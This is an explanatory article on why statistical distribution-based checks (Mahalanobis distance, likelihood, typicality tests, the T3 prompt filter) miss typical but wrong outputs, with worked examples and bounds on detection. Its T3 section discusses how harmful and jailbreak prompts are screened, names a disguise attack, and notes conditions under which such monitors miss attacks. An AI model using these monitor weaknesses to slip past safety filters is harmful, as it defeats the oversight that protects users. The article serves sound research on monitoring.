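# Why a statistically typical model output can still be wrong, and what distribution-based checks can and cannot detect

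## Typical outputs and correct outputs

A distribution-based check is a program that compares a machine learning model's output with a large collection of normal outputs and flags the output if it is far from them. Engineers add these checks to image classifiers, factory inspection cameras, simulators and language models, hoping to catch errors before anyone acts on them. The check measures how unusual an output is, but the people who rely on it mostly want to know whether the output is right.

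A language model continues a text by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. For example, a model given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of" might add "Chicago". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, which is not a logged output, to illustrate a class of errors that it measures in two open models. The sentence is fluent, Chicago is a city, as the prompt requires, and Obama's name appears with Chicago in many texts because he moved there in 1985 to work as a community organizer, married there in 1992 and taught at the University of Chicago from 1996 to 2004. But the completion is false, because he was born in Honolulu, according to the Obama Presidential Library's official biography, *President Barack Obama*, which also describes his years in Chicago.

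Errors of this sort get past people too. As a true sentence to set beside the false one, Cheang and colleagues offer "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago". The Obama Presidential Library lists his places of study after school as Occidental College in Los Angeles, Columbia University and Harvard Law School. In Chicago he worked and taught. So the "true" sentence appears to be false as well, and it is easy to read past because everything in it fits. (The slip does not touch their measurements, which used questions about parents, spouses and birth dates.)

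### Representations and reference populations

A neural network turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers called a vector, then passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector from the previous one. A representation of an input or an output is the vector the model uses to encode it. A representation taken from inside the model is called a hidden state, and in a language model it often holds several thousand numbers. An embedding is a representation that a model produces specifically so that software can compare texts or images.

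Training tends to give similar inputs nearby vectors. The last layer of a classifier computes its answer from the final hidden state with little more than weighted sums, so two cat photographs can both be classified as "cat" only if their vectors are similar in the directions those weights measure. Training adjusts the earlier layers until this is true of most cat photographs. Embedding models learn this more directly, since training typically rewards them for placing texts with the same meaning close together.

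"Similar" here means similar in the features that the training task required. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The task had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the dogs' vectors overlapped heavily with the cats' vectors. A distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC (explained below) of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

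A check identifies unusual vectors by comparing them with a reference population. To build this population, the operator runs the model over data that count as normal, usually the model's training data, and stores the resulting vectors or a statistical summary of them. The check then computes each new output's distance from the population and flags the output if the distance exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator.

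An output can belong to the reference population and still be wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) worked with an image classifier that mislabelled 127 of its own 50,000 training images. Common practice is to leave such images in the data used to fit a monitor. When they removed them before fitting one simple monitor, which draws a box around the vectors counted as normal, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% across 54 test settings, a small but statistically clear gain.

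The everyday sense of "typical" is also misleading in high dimensions. Here, an output is typical if it lies where the reference population puts most of its probability, which may not be where the density is highest. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, but nobody will ever see it, and practically every run will have about 600 heads. Vectors with thousands of entries behave in much the same way, so a point at the exact centre of the population can be very unusual. Li and colleagues add that there are several notions of typicality, that they can lead to quite different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

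Distribution-based checks are appealing because the operator needs no examples of errors. Training a detector on errors requires collecting many of them and comparing each output with the truth. A new system has not yet made many mistakes, and its later mistakes may not resemble its early ones. Li and colleagues ran a test relevant to this last problem. They trained a classifier to tell keyboards from porcupines and gave it an extra category for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as that category's examples. The extra category worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

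Operators already have normal data, and Guérin and colleagues describe fitting on those data alone as the usual setting for runtime monitors, the components that reject unsafe predictions while a system such as a landing drone or a surgical robot is operating. The approach relies on networks performing well on inputs that resemble their training data and badly on others, so that an input's distance from the training data can be used to predict error. This is true as a rough generalisation, but Guérin and colleagues object that the field came to evaluate monitors on how well they detect unusual inputs instead of how well they detect errors.

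### Unusual, unsure and incorrect

Discussions of these checks often run together three questions that have separate answers:

- *Is the output unusual?* This concerns the distance between its representation and the reference population.
- *Is the model unsure of it?* This concerns how the model's probability spreads over the possible answers. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give the simplest measure for a classifier: one minus the probability of the top answer.
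- *Is it correct?* This concerns a comparison with something outside the model, such as the facts, a document or a set of rules.

Typicality and correctness often go together. Cheang and colleagues contrast the Obama sentence with the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model with no information about the person may complete with "Portland". Such errors tend to have unusual hidden states and widely spread probabilities, so a distribution-based check has a good chance of catching them. Problems arise when an output is typical but wrong, or atypical but correct.

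An unusual output can be correct. In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google DeepMind says that Move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, and counts it among the program's winning moves. That figure is a probability of play, not a distance between vectors, but a check that used ordinary games as its reference population would probably have flagged the move. Guérin and colleagues measured a similar effect by brightening the test images of their classifier. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, 80.4% at twice the brightness setting and 37.9% at four times. A check that rejected every visibly overexposed image would discard many correct answers, and there is no obvious threshold for "overexposed".

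A typical error is a wrong output whose representation lies among those of correct outputs. The Obama sentence is one example. The image classifier in the brightness test also made typical errors, mislabelling about 6 in every 100 unaltered pictures.

A model can have low uncertainty on unusual inputs. Li and colleagues tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of pictures in 1,000 categories, on photographs of striped surfaces that came from a different collection and belonged to none of those categories. The classifiers' uncertainty on these photographs was indistinguishable from their uncertainty on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The study also tested uncertainty scores across 14 models and several outside collections. When the threshold was set so that 95% of ordinary images passed, more than 60% of the outside images also passed on average.

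A model can be unsure about a typical input. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures contain more than one nameable object, such as a keyboard with a coffee mug beside it, and the classifier splits its probability between defensible labels. Li and colleagues found clearly higher uncertainty on these pictures than on the rest of the set, even though they come from the same distribution as the training data.

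A language model can be unsure and still be correct. If it is asked to name one of the Beatles, it may split its probability among the four members, giving none much more than a quarter, though all four answers are correct. Kang and colleagues call uncertainty that comes from the question in this way aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned epistemic uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty is a warning of error, but a single probability figure mixes the two.

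The Obama sentence is also an example of a confident error. Cheang and colleagues found that when an error rests on a strong association, the model concentrates probability on a few answers, just as it does when it is correct. This confidence may hold only for one wording of the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) introduces the term "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer from a model that can answer the same or an equivalent question correctly elsewhere, without further training. For example, a model that completes the Obama sentence with "Chicago" might well answer "Honolulu" when the user asks for his birthplace in a different way.

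### Three kinds of correctness

What counts as a correct output depends on the task, and the word covers at least three standards.

An output can be *true of the world*. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a well-known failure in which Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first images of a planet outside the solar system, although NASA's records show that earlier images existed. An image classifier's output is true if the label matches what is in the picture. Kang and colleagues divide false claims about the world into contradictions, which conflict with known facts, and fabrications, in which the model invents something. Fabrications can be harder to refute, since there may be no record that mentions the invented thing.

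An output can be *faithful to a given source*, which is the standard for a summary, a translation or an answer drawn from a supplied document. Faithfulness can conflict with truth. If a document contains the misprint "Obama, born in Chicago" and the user asks where Obama was born according to the document, the faithful answer is "Chicago", which is false. Answering "Honolulu" would be true but unfaithful. Kang and colleagues describe this second failure as context inconsistency, in which the model relies on what it learned in training and contradicts the supplied text.

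An output can be *valid under the rules of a task*. A Go move has to be legal, a program has to compile, and a simulated object should not pass through a wall. Kang and colleagues count contradictions within a chain of reasoning as a form of unfaithfulness, but it is practical to keep rules separate from sources because software can often test a rule without any document or knowledge of the world. A valid output can still be false. For example, "Honolulu is in Illinois" follows logically from "all cities are in Illinois" and "Honolulu is a city".

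"Hallucination" usually refers to fluent, plausible output that is either false or unfaithful to the input. In work on simulated environments, it also refers to predicted states that could not follow from the previous state.

### Measuring a check

In this example with invented figures, a check assigns a distance score to each of ten outputs, and a person has established which outputs are wrong.

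| Output | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.1 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Status | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | correct | wrong | correct |

With the threshold at 7, the check flags A, B and C. A and B are two of the five wrong outputs, so the catch rate, which some papers call recall or coverage, is 40%. C is one of the five correct outputs, so the false positive rate is 20%. Like Move 37, C is unusual but correct. Output I, like the Obama sentence, is typical but wrong, and catching it requires a threshold below 2.6. The check then flags every output except J, which raises the catch rate to 100% and the false positive rate to 80%.

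Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, which makes it hard to compare two checks. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher score, meaning it looks more suspicious, than a randomly chosen correct one. Here there are 25 possible pairs of a wrong and a correct output. A and B each outscore all five correct outputs, D outscores four, G two and I one, so the wrong output scores higher in 17 of the 25 pairs and the AUROC is 0.68. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1.0. The curve itself plots the catch rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.

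These numbers don't depend on how common errors are, but the reviewer's workload does. Suppose the same check, with its threshold at 7, runs on 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. It catches 20 of the 50 but also flags 190 of the 950 correct outputs, so only about one flag in ten points to a real error.

An AUROC or a catch rate also depends on what the experimenter set out to catch. Many published figures for distribution-based checks describe how well a score separates foreign inputs from familiar ones, but readers can easily mistake them for figures about errors. Guérin and colleagues measured the difference by mixing ordinary test images with images from classes that the network had never learned. They simulated a detector that flagged every foreign image and no ordinary one, which gives it a perfect score on the usual measure. The network's answers on foreign images were all wrong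 by construction, so the detector caught all of those errors, but it missed every error on ordinary images. In at least half of the 18 experiments, it caught less than 93% of all errors. When blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images replaced the foreign ones, the detector caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

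## How a check measures distance from a reference population

An engineer building a distribution-based check must choose a set of reference outputs, a way to represent outputs as vectors, a statistical description of the reference vectors, and a threshold. Each choice changes which outputs count as unusual. Published checks differ mostly in the statistical description they use.

### From reference outputs to a threshold

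The reference outputs may be training data or answers that people have approved, and they need not be free of errors. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) added known anomalies to the training data of a detector for tabular data (rows of measurements, as in a spreadsheet). Raising the share of anomalies from 1% to 5% lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04 on each of three datasets. But if one kind of error is common in the reference population, the check will treat that error as normal.

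The engineer then has to choose how to represent each output as a vector. A language model computes a hidden state at every layer for every token (a word or word fragment), so a 50-token answer passing through 32 layers yields 1,600 vectors. Engineers often pick one layer and either take the vector at the last token or average the vectors of all tokens. Averaging can hide a local mistake, since one wrong token contributes only a fiftieth of the average in a 50-token answer. Engineers can also pass the finished text to a separate embedding model, which gives one vector for the whole text.

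To set the threshold, the engineer can score some reference outputs held back from the fitting step and choose the value that 95% of them stay below. The check will then flag about 5% of normal outputs. A threshold based on the fitting data would flag more, because the fitted description matches that data better than it matches new outputs. The engineer can set the threshold without knowing how many wrong outputs fall on either side of it.

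### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between an output's vector z and the mean μ of the reference population. This treats all directions alike, although most populations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the difference:

D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each entry of the vectors varies and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences along directions where the population varies a lot and stretches them along directions where it varies little.

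Suppose a representation has only two numbers. The reference population has its mean at (0, 0), each number has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so the two numbers usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, about 1.41. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

D²(1, 1) = (1 + 1 − 1.6) / 0.36 = 1.11

D²(1, −1) = (1 + 1 + 1.6) / 0.36 = 10

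The 0.36 is the determinant of Σ, 1 − 0.8². If the population is Gaussian (a single bell-shaped cloud), 95% of it has a squared distance below 5.99. With that threshold, the check flags only (1, −1). The point (1, 1) is ordinary, since 57% of the reference population lies farther out, while fewer than 1% of reference outputs are as extreme as (1, −1).

This calculation does not depend on whether an output is true. The check would pass the false answer "Chicago" if a language model encoded it at (1, 1), and would flag a true answer encoded at (1, −1).

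Adjusting for covariance can make a large difference on real text. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two distances on embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. Euclidean distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance separated them with an AUROC of 0.944.

Mahalanobis distance relies on the mean and covariance describing the population well, as they do for a single Gaussian cloud. It also requires enough data to estimate the covariance matrix Σ. For vectors with 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and if there are fewer reference outputs than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse. In that case, engineers reduce the number of dimensions or add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ.

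### Populations with several clusters

A single Gaussian can fit the reference outputs badly when they form separate groups. Suppose the representation is one number, and half the reference outputs cluster around −5 and half around 5, each cluster with variance 1. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 26. The usual 95% threshold in one dimension is 3.84.

| New output at | What lies there | D² with one Gaussian | D² to the nearest cluster |
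|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost nothing | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | the centre of a cluster | 0.96 | 0 |
| 9 | almost nothing | 3.12 | 16 |

The single Gaussian gives its best possible score to the empty gap between the clusters. It also passes the output at 9, even though that output is four standard deviations from the nearest cluster's centre. Measuring the distance to the nearest cluster instead fixes both mistakes.

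For a classifier, the obvious clusters are the classes. The check computes a mean μ_c for each class c, usually with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and takes the smallest distance:

D²_class(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This assumes that each class forms one Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. Open-ended text has no ready-made classes, so a clustering algorithm has to find the groups, for example by fitting a mixture of Gaussians.

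Clustering doesn't always help. Ganguly and colleagues also tested Mahalanobis distance on a harder comparison, in which the reference population combined several collections of instructions and the texts to detect came from six benchmarks of toxic language. The AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.73. A mixture of eight Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix improved these figures by less than 0.004. Either eight Gaussians of identical shape were still a poor description of the instructions, or many of the toxic texts lay among the instructions.

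Relative Mahalanobis distance deals with a different problem. Some outputs are far from every population for reasons that have nothing to do with the task, such as an odd format. The check fits a second Gaussian to a broad background population, for example general web text, and subtracts:

D²_rel(z) = D²_class(z) − D²_background(z)

An oddity that adds equally to both distances cancels out, leaving a comparison between two Gaussian descriptions. This comparison works only if the background population is broader than the reference population. Relative Mahalanobis distance has not solved the problem for language model errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores and found both Mahalanobis distance and its relative version among the worst five in 10 of 12 settings.

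A check can also avoid fitting a shape at all. It stores the reference vectors and measures the distance from the new output to its k-th nearest neighbour among them:

d_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

In the two-cluster example, an output at 0 gets a high score because it has no close neighbours, and the engineer doesn't have to choose the number of clusters. On the six toxicity benchmarks, this score reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84, well above the Gaussian scores. The score assumes that a given distance means the same thing everywhere in the space. If one cluster is tight and another loose, a threshold that suits the tight one will flag many normal outputs in the loose one.

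Ganguly and colleagues tried to correct for this in their method. The method draws a ball around each reference vector, and they replaced the balls with ellipsoids fitted to each vector's neighbours. In spaces with so many dimensions, the ellipsoids became extremely elongated, the distances became unstable, and the results approached chance.

### Likelihood

All these scores can be compared with a more general one. A density model assigns a probability density p(z) to every possible vector, and the check uses its negative logarithm, so that rarer regions get higher scores:

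s(z) = −log p(z)

For a single Gaussian, this is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank outputs identically. Neural networks can learn much more complicated densities. A normalizing flow, for example, is a network that learns a reversible function f from the data to a simple Gaussian. Its likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_Gauss(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses space around x. A language model also assigns a likelihood to a whole text, and the logarithm of that likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities of the text's tokens.

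A likelihood score relies on the density model being accurate and on low density being a sign of abnormality. The second assumption is questionable because density depends on how the data are described. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides spread evenly between 1 and 2 centimetres. The probability density is the same for every tile when they are described by side length, but it is twice as high for the smallest tiles as for the largest when they are described by area. A likelihood score would therefore treat the large tiles as less normal if it used area but not if it used side length, even though the tiles are the same.

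### The typical set

Likelihood also has the problem shown by the coin tosses, that the most probable outcome practically never occurs. In a 100-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, the squared distance of a random point from the mean is a sum of 100 squares that each average 1. The sum is usually near 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The mean has the highest density of any point, but its squared distance is 0, about seven standard deviations below the average.

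This happens because there is so little space near the centre. A thin shell at distance 10 has 10⁹⁹ times the volume of an equally thin shell at distance 1. The density at distance 10 is lower by a factor of only about 10²¹, so nearly all points lie in a narrow band around distance 10, called the typical set. Text embeddings can show the same pattern. Ganguly and colleagues measured 10,000 embeddings of safe instructions, each with 1,024 dimensions, and found that their distances from the mean closely followed the Gaussian prediction.

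A check that flags only large distances passes everything near the centre. In the 100-dimensional example, a one-sided 95% threshold accepts any squared distance up to about 124, including 0. A two-sided check accepts only values between about 74 and 130.

This problem became well known through image models. Researchers trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of frogs, ships, trucks and other subjects. The model assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to its own training images. Kim and colleagues cite an AUROC of 6.4% for this pair of collections, which means the house number received the higher likelihood in about 94% of comparisons. Yet images sampled from a model trained on CIFAR-10 never look like house numbers.

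Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether data lie in the model's typical set instead of whether they have high density. Their test takes a batch of M inputs, which may be a single one, and computes

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

H is the model's entropy, the average of −log p over data that follow the model's distribution. In practice, the test uses an estimate of H from the training set, which detected foreign data much better than an estimate from samples drawn from the model. A large ε̂ means the batch is either less likely or more likely than normal data, and the test rejects it in either case.

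To set the threshold, Nalisnick and colleagues drew many random batches of the same size from held-out normal data, computed ε̂ for each, and took a high percentile of the results, such as the 99th. The test detected foreign images in several cases where plain likelihood had failed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. It also misses foreign data whose typical set lies inside the model's own.

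Plain likelihood can detect anomalies better than the typicality test. Kim and colleagues compared the two on tabular data, and likelihood did better on every aggregate measure. Across 47 tabular datasets, a simple normalizing flow with a one-sided likelihood threshold had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of 14 detectors, and it fell below 0.5 on only one dataset. A likely reason is that most anomalies in these tables have low likelihood. A two-sided test then catches few extra anomalies, and it also gives suspicious scores to normal rows with unusually high likelihood.

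Kim and colleagues explain the contrast with images partly through dimension and spread. For a perfectly trained model, the average log-likelihood of normal data P minus that of foreign data Q is

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL(Q‖P) measures how different Q is from P and is never negative. H is entropy, which measures how spread out each distribution is. If the foreign data are much more concentrated than the normal data, the total can be negative, and then even a perfect model gives the foreign data higher likelihoods.

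To see the role of dimension, let P be a standard Gaussian and let Q have the same mean but half the variance in every direction. In two dimensions, a random point from Q scores as more unusual than a random point from P one time in three. In 100 dimensions, this happens less than one time in 1,000. Most of the 47 tables had fewer than 100 columns, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. When Kim and colleagues compressed images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-100 photographs rose from 0.08 to 0.35. This is still worse than chance, so dimension cannot be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues also point to the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels.

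Embeddings fall somewhere between tables and raw images. They can avoid the problems of raw images but still contain little information that a score can use. In the same study, plain likelihood beat six other neural detectors on nine of ten sets of image and text embeddings, but its scores on text ranged from 0.50 on film reviews to 0.76 on news articles.

### Trust The Typical

Strong recent support for modelling only normal data comes from Trust The Typical (T3), which Ganguly and colleagues built to screen prompts sent to language models. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful prompts, but T3 learns only from safe ones and flags prompts that differ from them.

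The system passes each prompt through three embedding models and scales the resulting vectors to length 1. For each model it computes four numbers from nearest neighbours:

- **Precision** records whether the new prompt falls inside any of the balls drawn around reference prompts, where each ball just reaches its centre's k-th nearest reference neighbour.
- **Density** is based on how many of those balls contain the new prompt.
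- **Recall** uses a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. It is the share of reference prompts inside this ball.
- **Coverage** records whether that ball contains any reference prompt at all.

Recall and coverage here are unrelated to the catch rate. If the new prompts come from the same population as the reference prompts, a ball that holds k of the n new prompts should on average hold the same fraction, k/n, of the reference prompts. A much smaller fraction suggests that the new prompts are concentrated in a region where safe prompts are rare.

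T3 collects the four numbers from each embedding model into a list of twelve. It then fits a model to the lists from safe prompts, using either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. Because this last stage checks for any unusual combination of numbers, it can in principle flag a prompt for being too close to the reference population as well as too far from it. This may help explain T3's AUROC of 0.97 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 there because the harmful requests usually lay closer to the centre than safe prompts did.

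The next table compares the AUROC of the better of the two T3 versions on nine test sets with the best result from the filters trained on harmful content and the commercial moderation services that Ganguly and colleagues tested.

| Test set | T3 | Best other filter |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.89 |
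| OR-Bench | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.84 |

These results are impressive because T3 was trained without any harmful prompts. It reached an AUROC of roughly 0.9 with about 1,000 safe examples, and one version stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 across 14 languages on a toxicity benchmark. T3 can also check text while a language model is generating it. Checking every 20 tokens added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000, although the model in that test was very small.

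Some of the success may come from differences other than harm. In most of these tests, the safe examples were instructions written for a chatbot, while the harmful ones came from another source, such as social media posts. A detector could score well by telling posts from instructions. OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark, and the safe ones are prompts that language models often refuse by mistake. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of these safe prompts and tested it on 1,500 other safe prompts and 600 harmful ones. T3's AUROC of 0.93 on this test is probably the best evidence that it can detect harm itself, though a filter trained on harmful examples did just as well.

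Ganguly and colleagues report a "false positive rate", which they define as the share of safe prompts flagged when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones. Their figures better fit the reverse measure, the share of harmful prompts missed when 95% of safe prompts pass. For example, one T3 version has a reported rate of 22.17% on OR-Bench. That matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, but no whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts gives that rate. If the figures do use the reverse measure, the reported 10- to 40-fold reductions in false alarms are reductions in missed harmful prompts.

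T3's result for a prompt also depends on the other new prompts, since recall and coverage compare it with them. When Ganguly and colleagues removed those two measures, the reported error rate rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. A benchmark supplies many harmful prompts at once, and they can form a dense group. A single harmful prompt among ordinary traffic has mostly safe neighbours, so its ball must be larger to reach them and will probably include reference prompts too. The benchmark figures may therefore understate the error rate for a service in which attacks are rare.

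Ganguly and colleagues also looked for cases where the approach should fail. T3 still separated 46 prompts from an attack called HILL, which disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. It failed on hh-rlhf, a collection of paired chatbot responses in which people preferred one response to the other. With the preferred responses as the reference population, neither T3 nor any other method they tested did much better than chance at picking out the rejected ones. Ganguly and colleagues blame the reference data, since some of the preferred responses contained profanity and other toxic text. But the two responses in a pair were also nearly identical as vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means the same direction), and sometimes they differed by a single word, as a true answer and a false one can.

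## Why distance from a population cannot establish correctness

T3's failure to pick out the rejected chatbot responses may have had a practical cause, such as poor reference data or embeddings that blurred the difference. Engineers can work on such problems. But even a check with perfect reference data and a perfect statistical description of that data would miss some errors, because it never receives the information that makes the output wrong.

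### Answers without their questions

Suppose a language model correctly names four capitals: Paris for France, Tokyo for Japan, Nairobi for Kenya and Ankara for Turkey. If it instead answers Paris for Japan, Tokyo for Kenya, Nairobi for Turkey and Ankara for France, every answer is false, but the set of answers is the same.

A check that receives only the answers computes the same four scores both times, say 1.2, 2.0, 2.7 and 4.1. Of the 16 ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one, the wrong answer scores higher in six, lower in six, and the same in four. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 8/16, or 0.5, and no other score computed from the same answers would change it. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank stocks, proves the general rule that if the data behind a score have the same distribution in both classes, the AUROC is one half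 for every statistic and every sample size.

The reassignment works whenever no single answer is right for more than half of the questions. In a yes/no quiz where 60 of the 100 correct answers are "yes", some of those answers would have to go to other "yes" questions, where they would still be correct. The reassignment also requires a representation that doesn't depend on the question. An embedding of the answer text meets this condition, but a hidden state from the end of a language model's answer usually doesn't, because the model computed it from the question as well.

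The result of 0.5 applies to reassigned answers. A model's own mistakes might differ as a group from its correct answers, for example by naming more obscure places. A check that receives only the answers could then catch some of those mistakes.

### Questions and answers together

A check that uses the question as well as the answer can catch many of these swaps. In the earlier example, Mahalanobis distance flagged the point (1, −1) because the combination was unusual, though each number was ordinary. If the first number encodes the question and the second the answer, (1, −1) is a swapped pair. "The capital of Turkey is Nairobi" is likewise an unusual combination of common names.

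A co-occurrence check measures whether a question and answer usually appear together, but false pairs can do so too. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Turkey, and a collection of texts mentions Turkey with Istanbul 900 times, with Ankara 300 times and with Nairobi twice. A check that flags pairs with fewer than 100 joint mentions would flag Nairobi but pass Istanbul. To flag Istanbul, the operator would have to set the threshold above 900, and the check would then also flag Ankara, the correct answer.

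A check could score a false statement as more typical than a true one even if its reference population contains only correct pairs of countries and capitals. If the population includes Turkey and Ankara, the check can in effect look up the answer, but otherwise it has to extrapolate from other countries. Most capitals, including Paris, Tokyo and Nairobi, are the largest city in their country. Istanbul is Turkey's largest city, so it fits this pattern better than Ankara does.

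### Facts that change

The sentence "The president of the United States is Joe Biden" was true on the morning of January 20, 2025, and false that afternoon. Suppose a check passes a text x through a fixed model f and applies a fixed scoring rule T to the resulting vector:

s(x) = T(f(x))

The text is the same at both times, so it gets the same score and verdict, and one of the two verdicts must be wrong. This is true whether T is a distance, a likelihood or a trained classifier, and however capable f is.

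To get both verdicts right, the check needs an input that changes when the fact does. Adding the date to the text helps only if the model or the scoring rule already contains information about what happened by that date. The operator could also update the reference population with newer text, which may make the old sentence unusual. The check would then depend on what people had written since the change, so it would lag behind the fact until they had written enough.

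The same argument applies to the other standards of correctness. "Sales rose in March" may be faithful to one company report and contradict another, but a check that doesn't receive the report must give the sentence the same score either way. Similarly, a check can't establish that a chess move is legal without the board position, because the same move can be legal in one position and illegal in another.

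### How overlap limits detection

In these examples, the check had nothing at all to distinguish the correct output from the wrong one. More often the two populations overlap only partly, and the amount of overlap sets a ceiling on what any check can achieve. Let P be the distribution of representations of correct outputs and Q the distribution for wrong outputs. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same region A:

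TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the following invented example, the representations fall into four groups.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct outputs | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of wrong outputs | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |

Groups 3 and 4 together contain 50% of the wrong outputs and 30% of the correct ones. No other choice of groups gives a larger gap, so the total variation distance is 0.2.

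A check with a threshold also picks out a region A and flags everything in it. Its catch rate is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A), so by the definition of TV

catch rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applied this inequality to telling machine-written text from human text. If the total variation distance (TV) between correct and wrong outputs is 0.2, a check that flags 5% of correct outputs can catch at most 25% of wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the check catches 12 or 13 of them at best and also flags about 47 correct outputs.

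The ceiling on the AUROC follows from the same inequality, since the curve of catch rate against false positive rate can never rise above the line "false positive rate + TV" or above 1. The area under this limit is

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest catch rate at 5% false positives | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.875 |
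| 0.8 | 85% | 0.98 |

The best possible check often falls short of this AUROC ceiling. In the four-group example, the best order for flagging groups is 4, 3, 1, 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.61, below the ceiling of 0.68. This contradicts Chakraborty and colleagues' claim that the best detector reaches the ceiling for any pair of distributions. The best detector can always reach, at one threshold, the largest possible gap between catch rate and false positive rate.

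*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) describes a special case in which a detector reaches the AUROC ceiling. If the total variation distance is 0.2, for example, a fifth of the wrong outputs lie where no correct output does, and the rest are distributed like the correct outputs with the densest fifth removed. The detector in this case scores outputs by density alone, so a distribution-based check can sometimes be as good as any possible check.

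A measured AUROC gives a minimum for TV. For example, an AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. A low AUROC doesn't prove that TV is small, though, because a different score might separate the same vectors better.

### More processing cannot reduce the overlap

Passing the vectors through another network cannot increase the TV between the two populations. Any region of the network's outputs corresponds to a region of the original vectors, namely all the vectors that the network maps into it. The two regions have the same probability as each other under P, and likewise under Q. The largest gap between P and Q after the extra step therefore already existed before it.

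The step can make the gap smaller. If it merges groups 2 and 3 in the example, the merged group contains 50% of the correct outputs and 50% of the wrong ones, and TV drops from 0.2 to 0.1. Further processing can still make an existing difference easier to detect with a simple score. Raising TV requires new information, such as the question, the source document or today's date.

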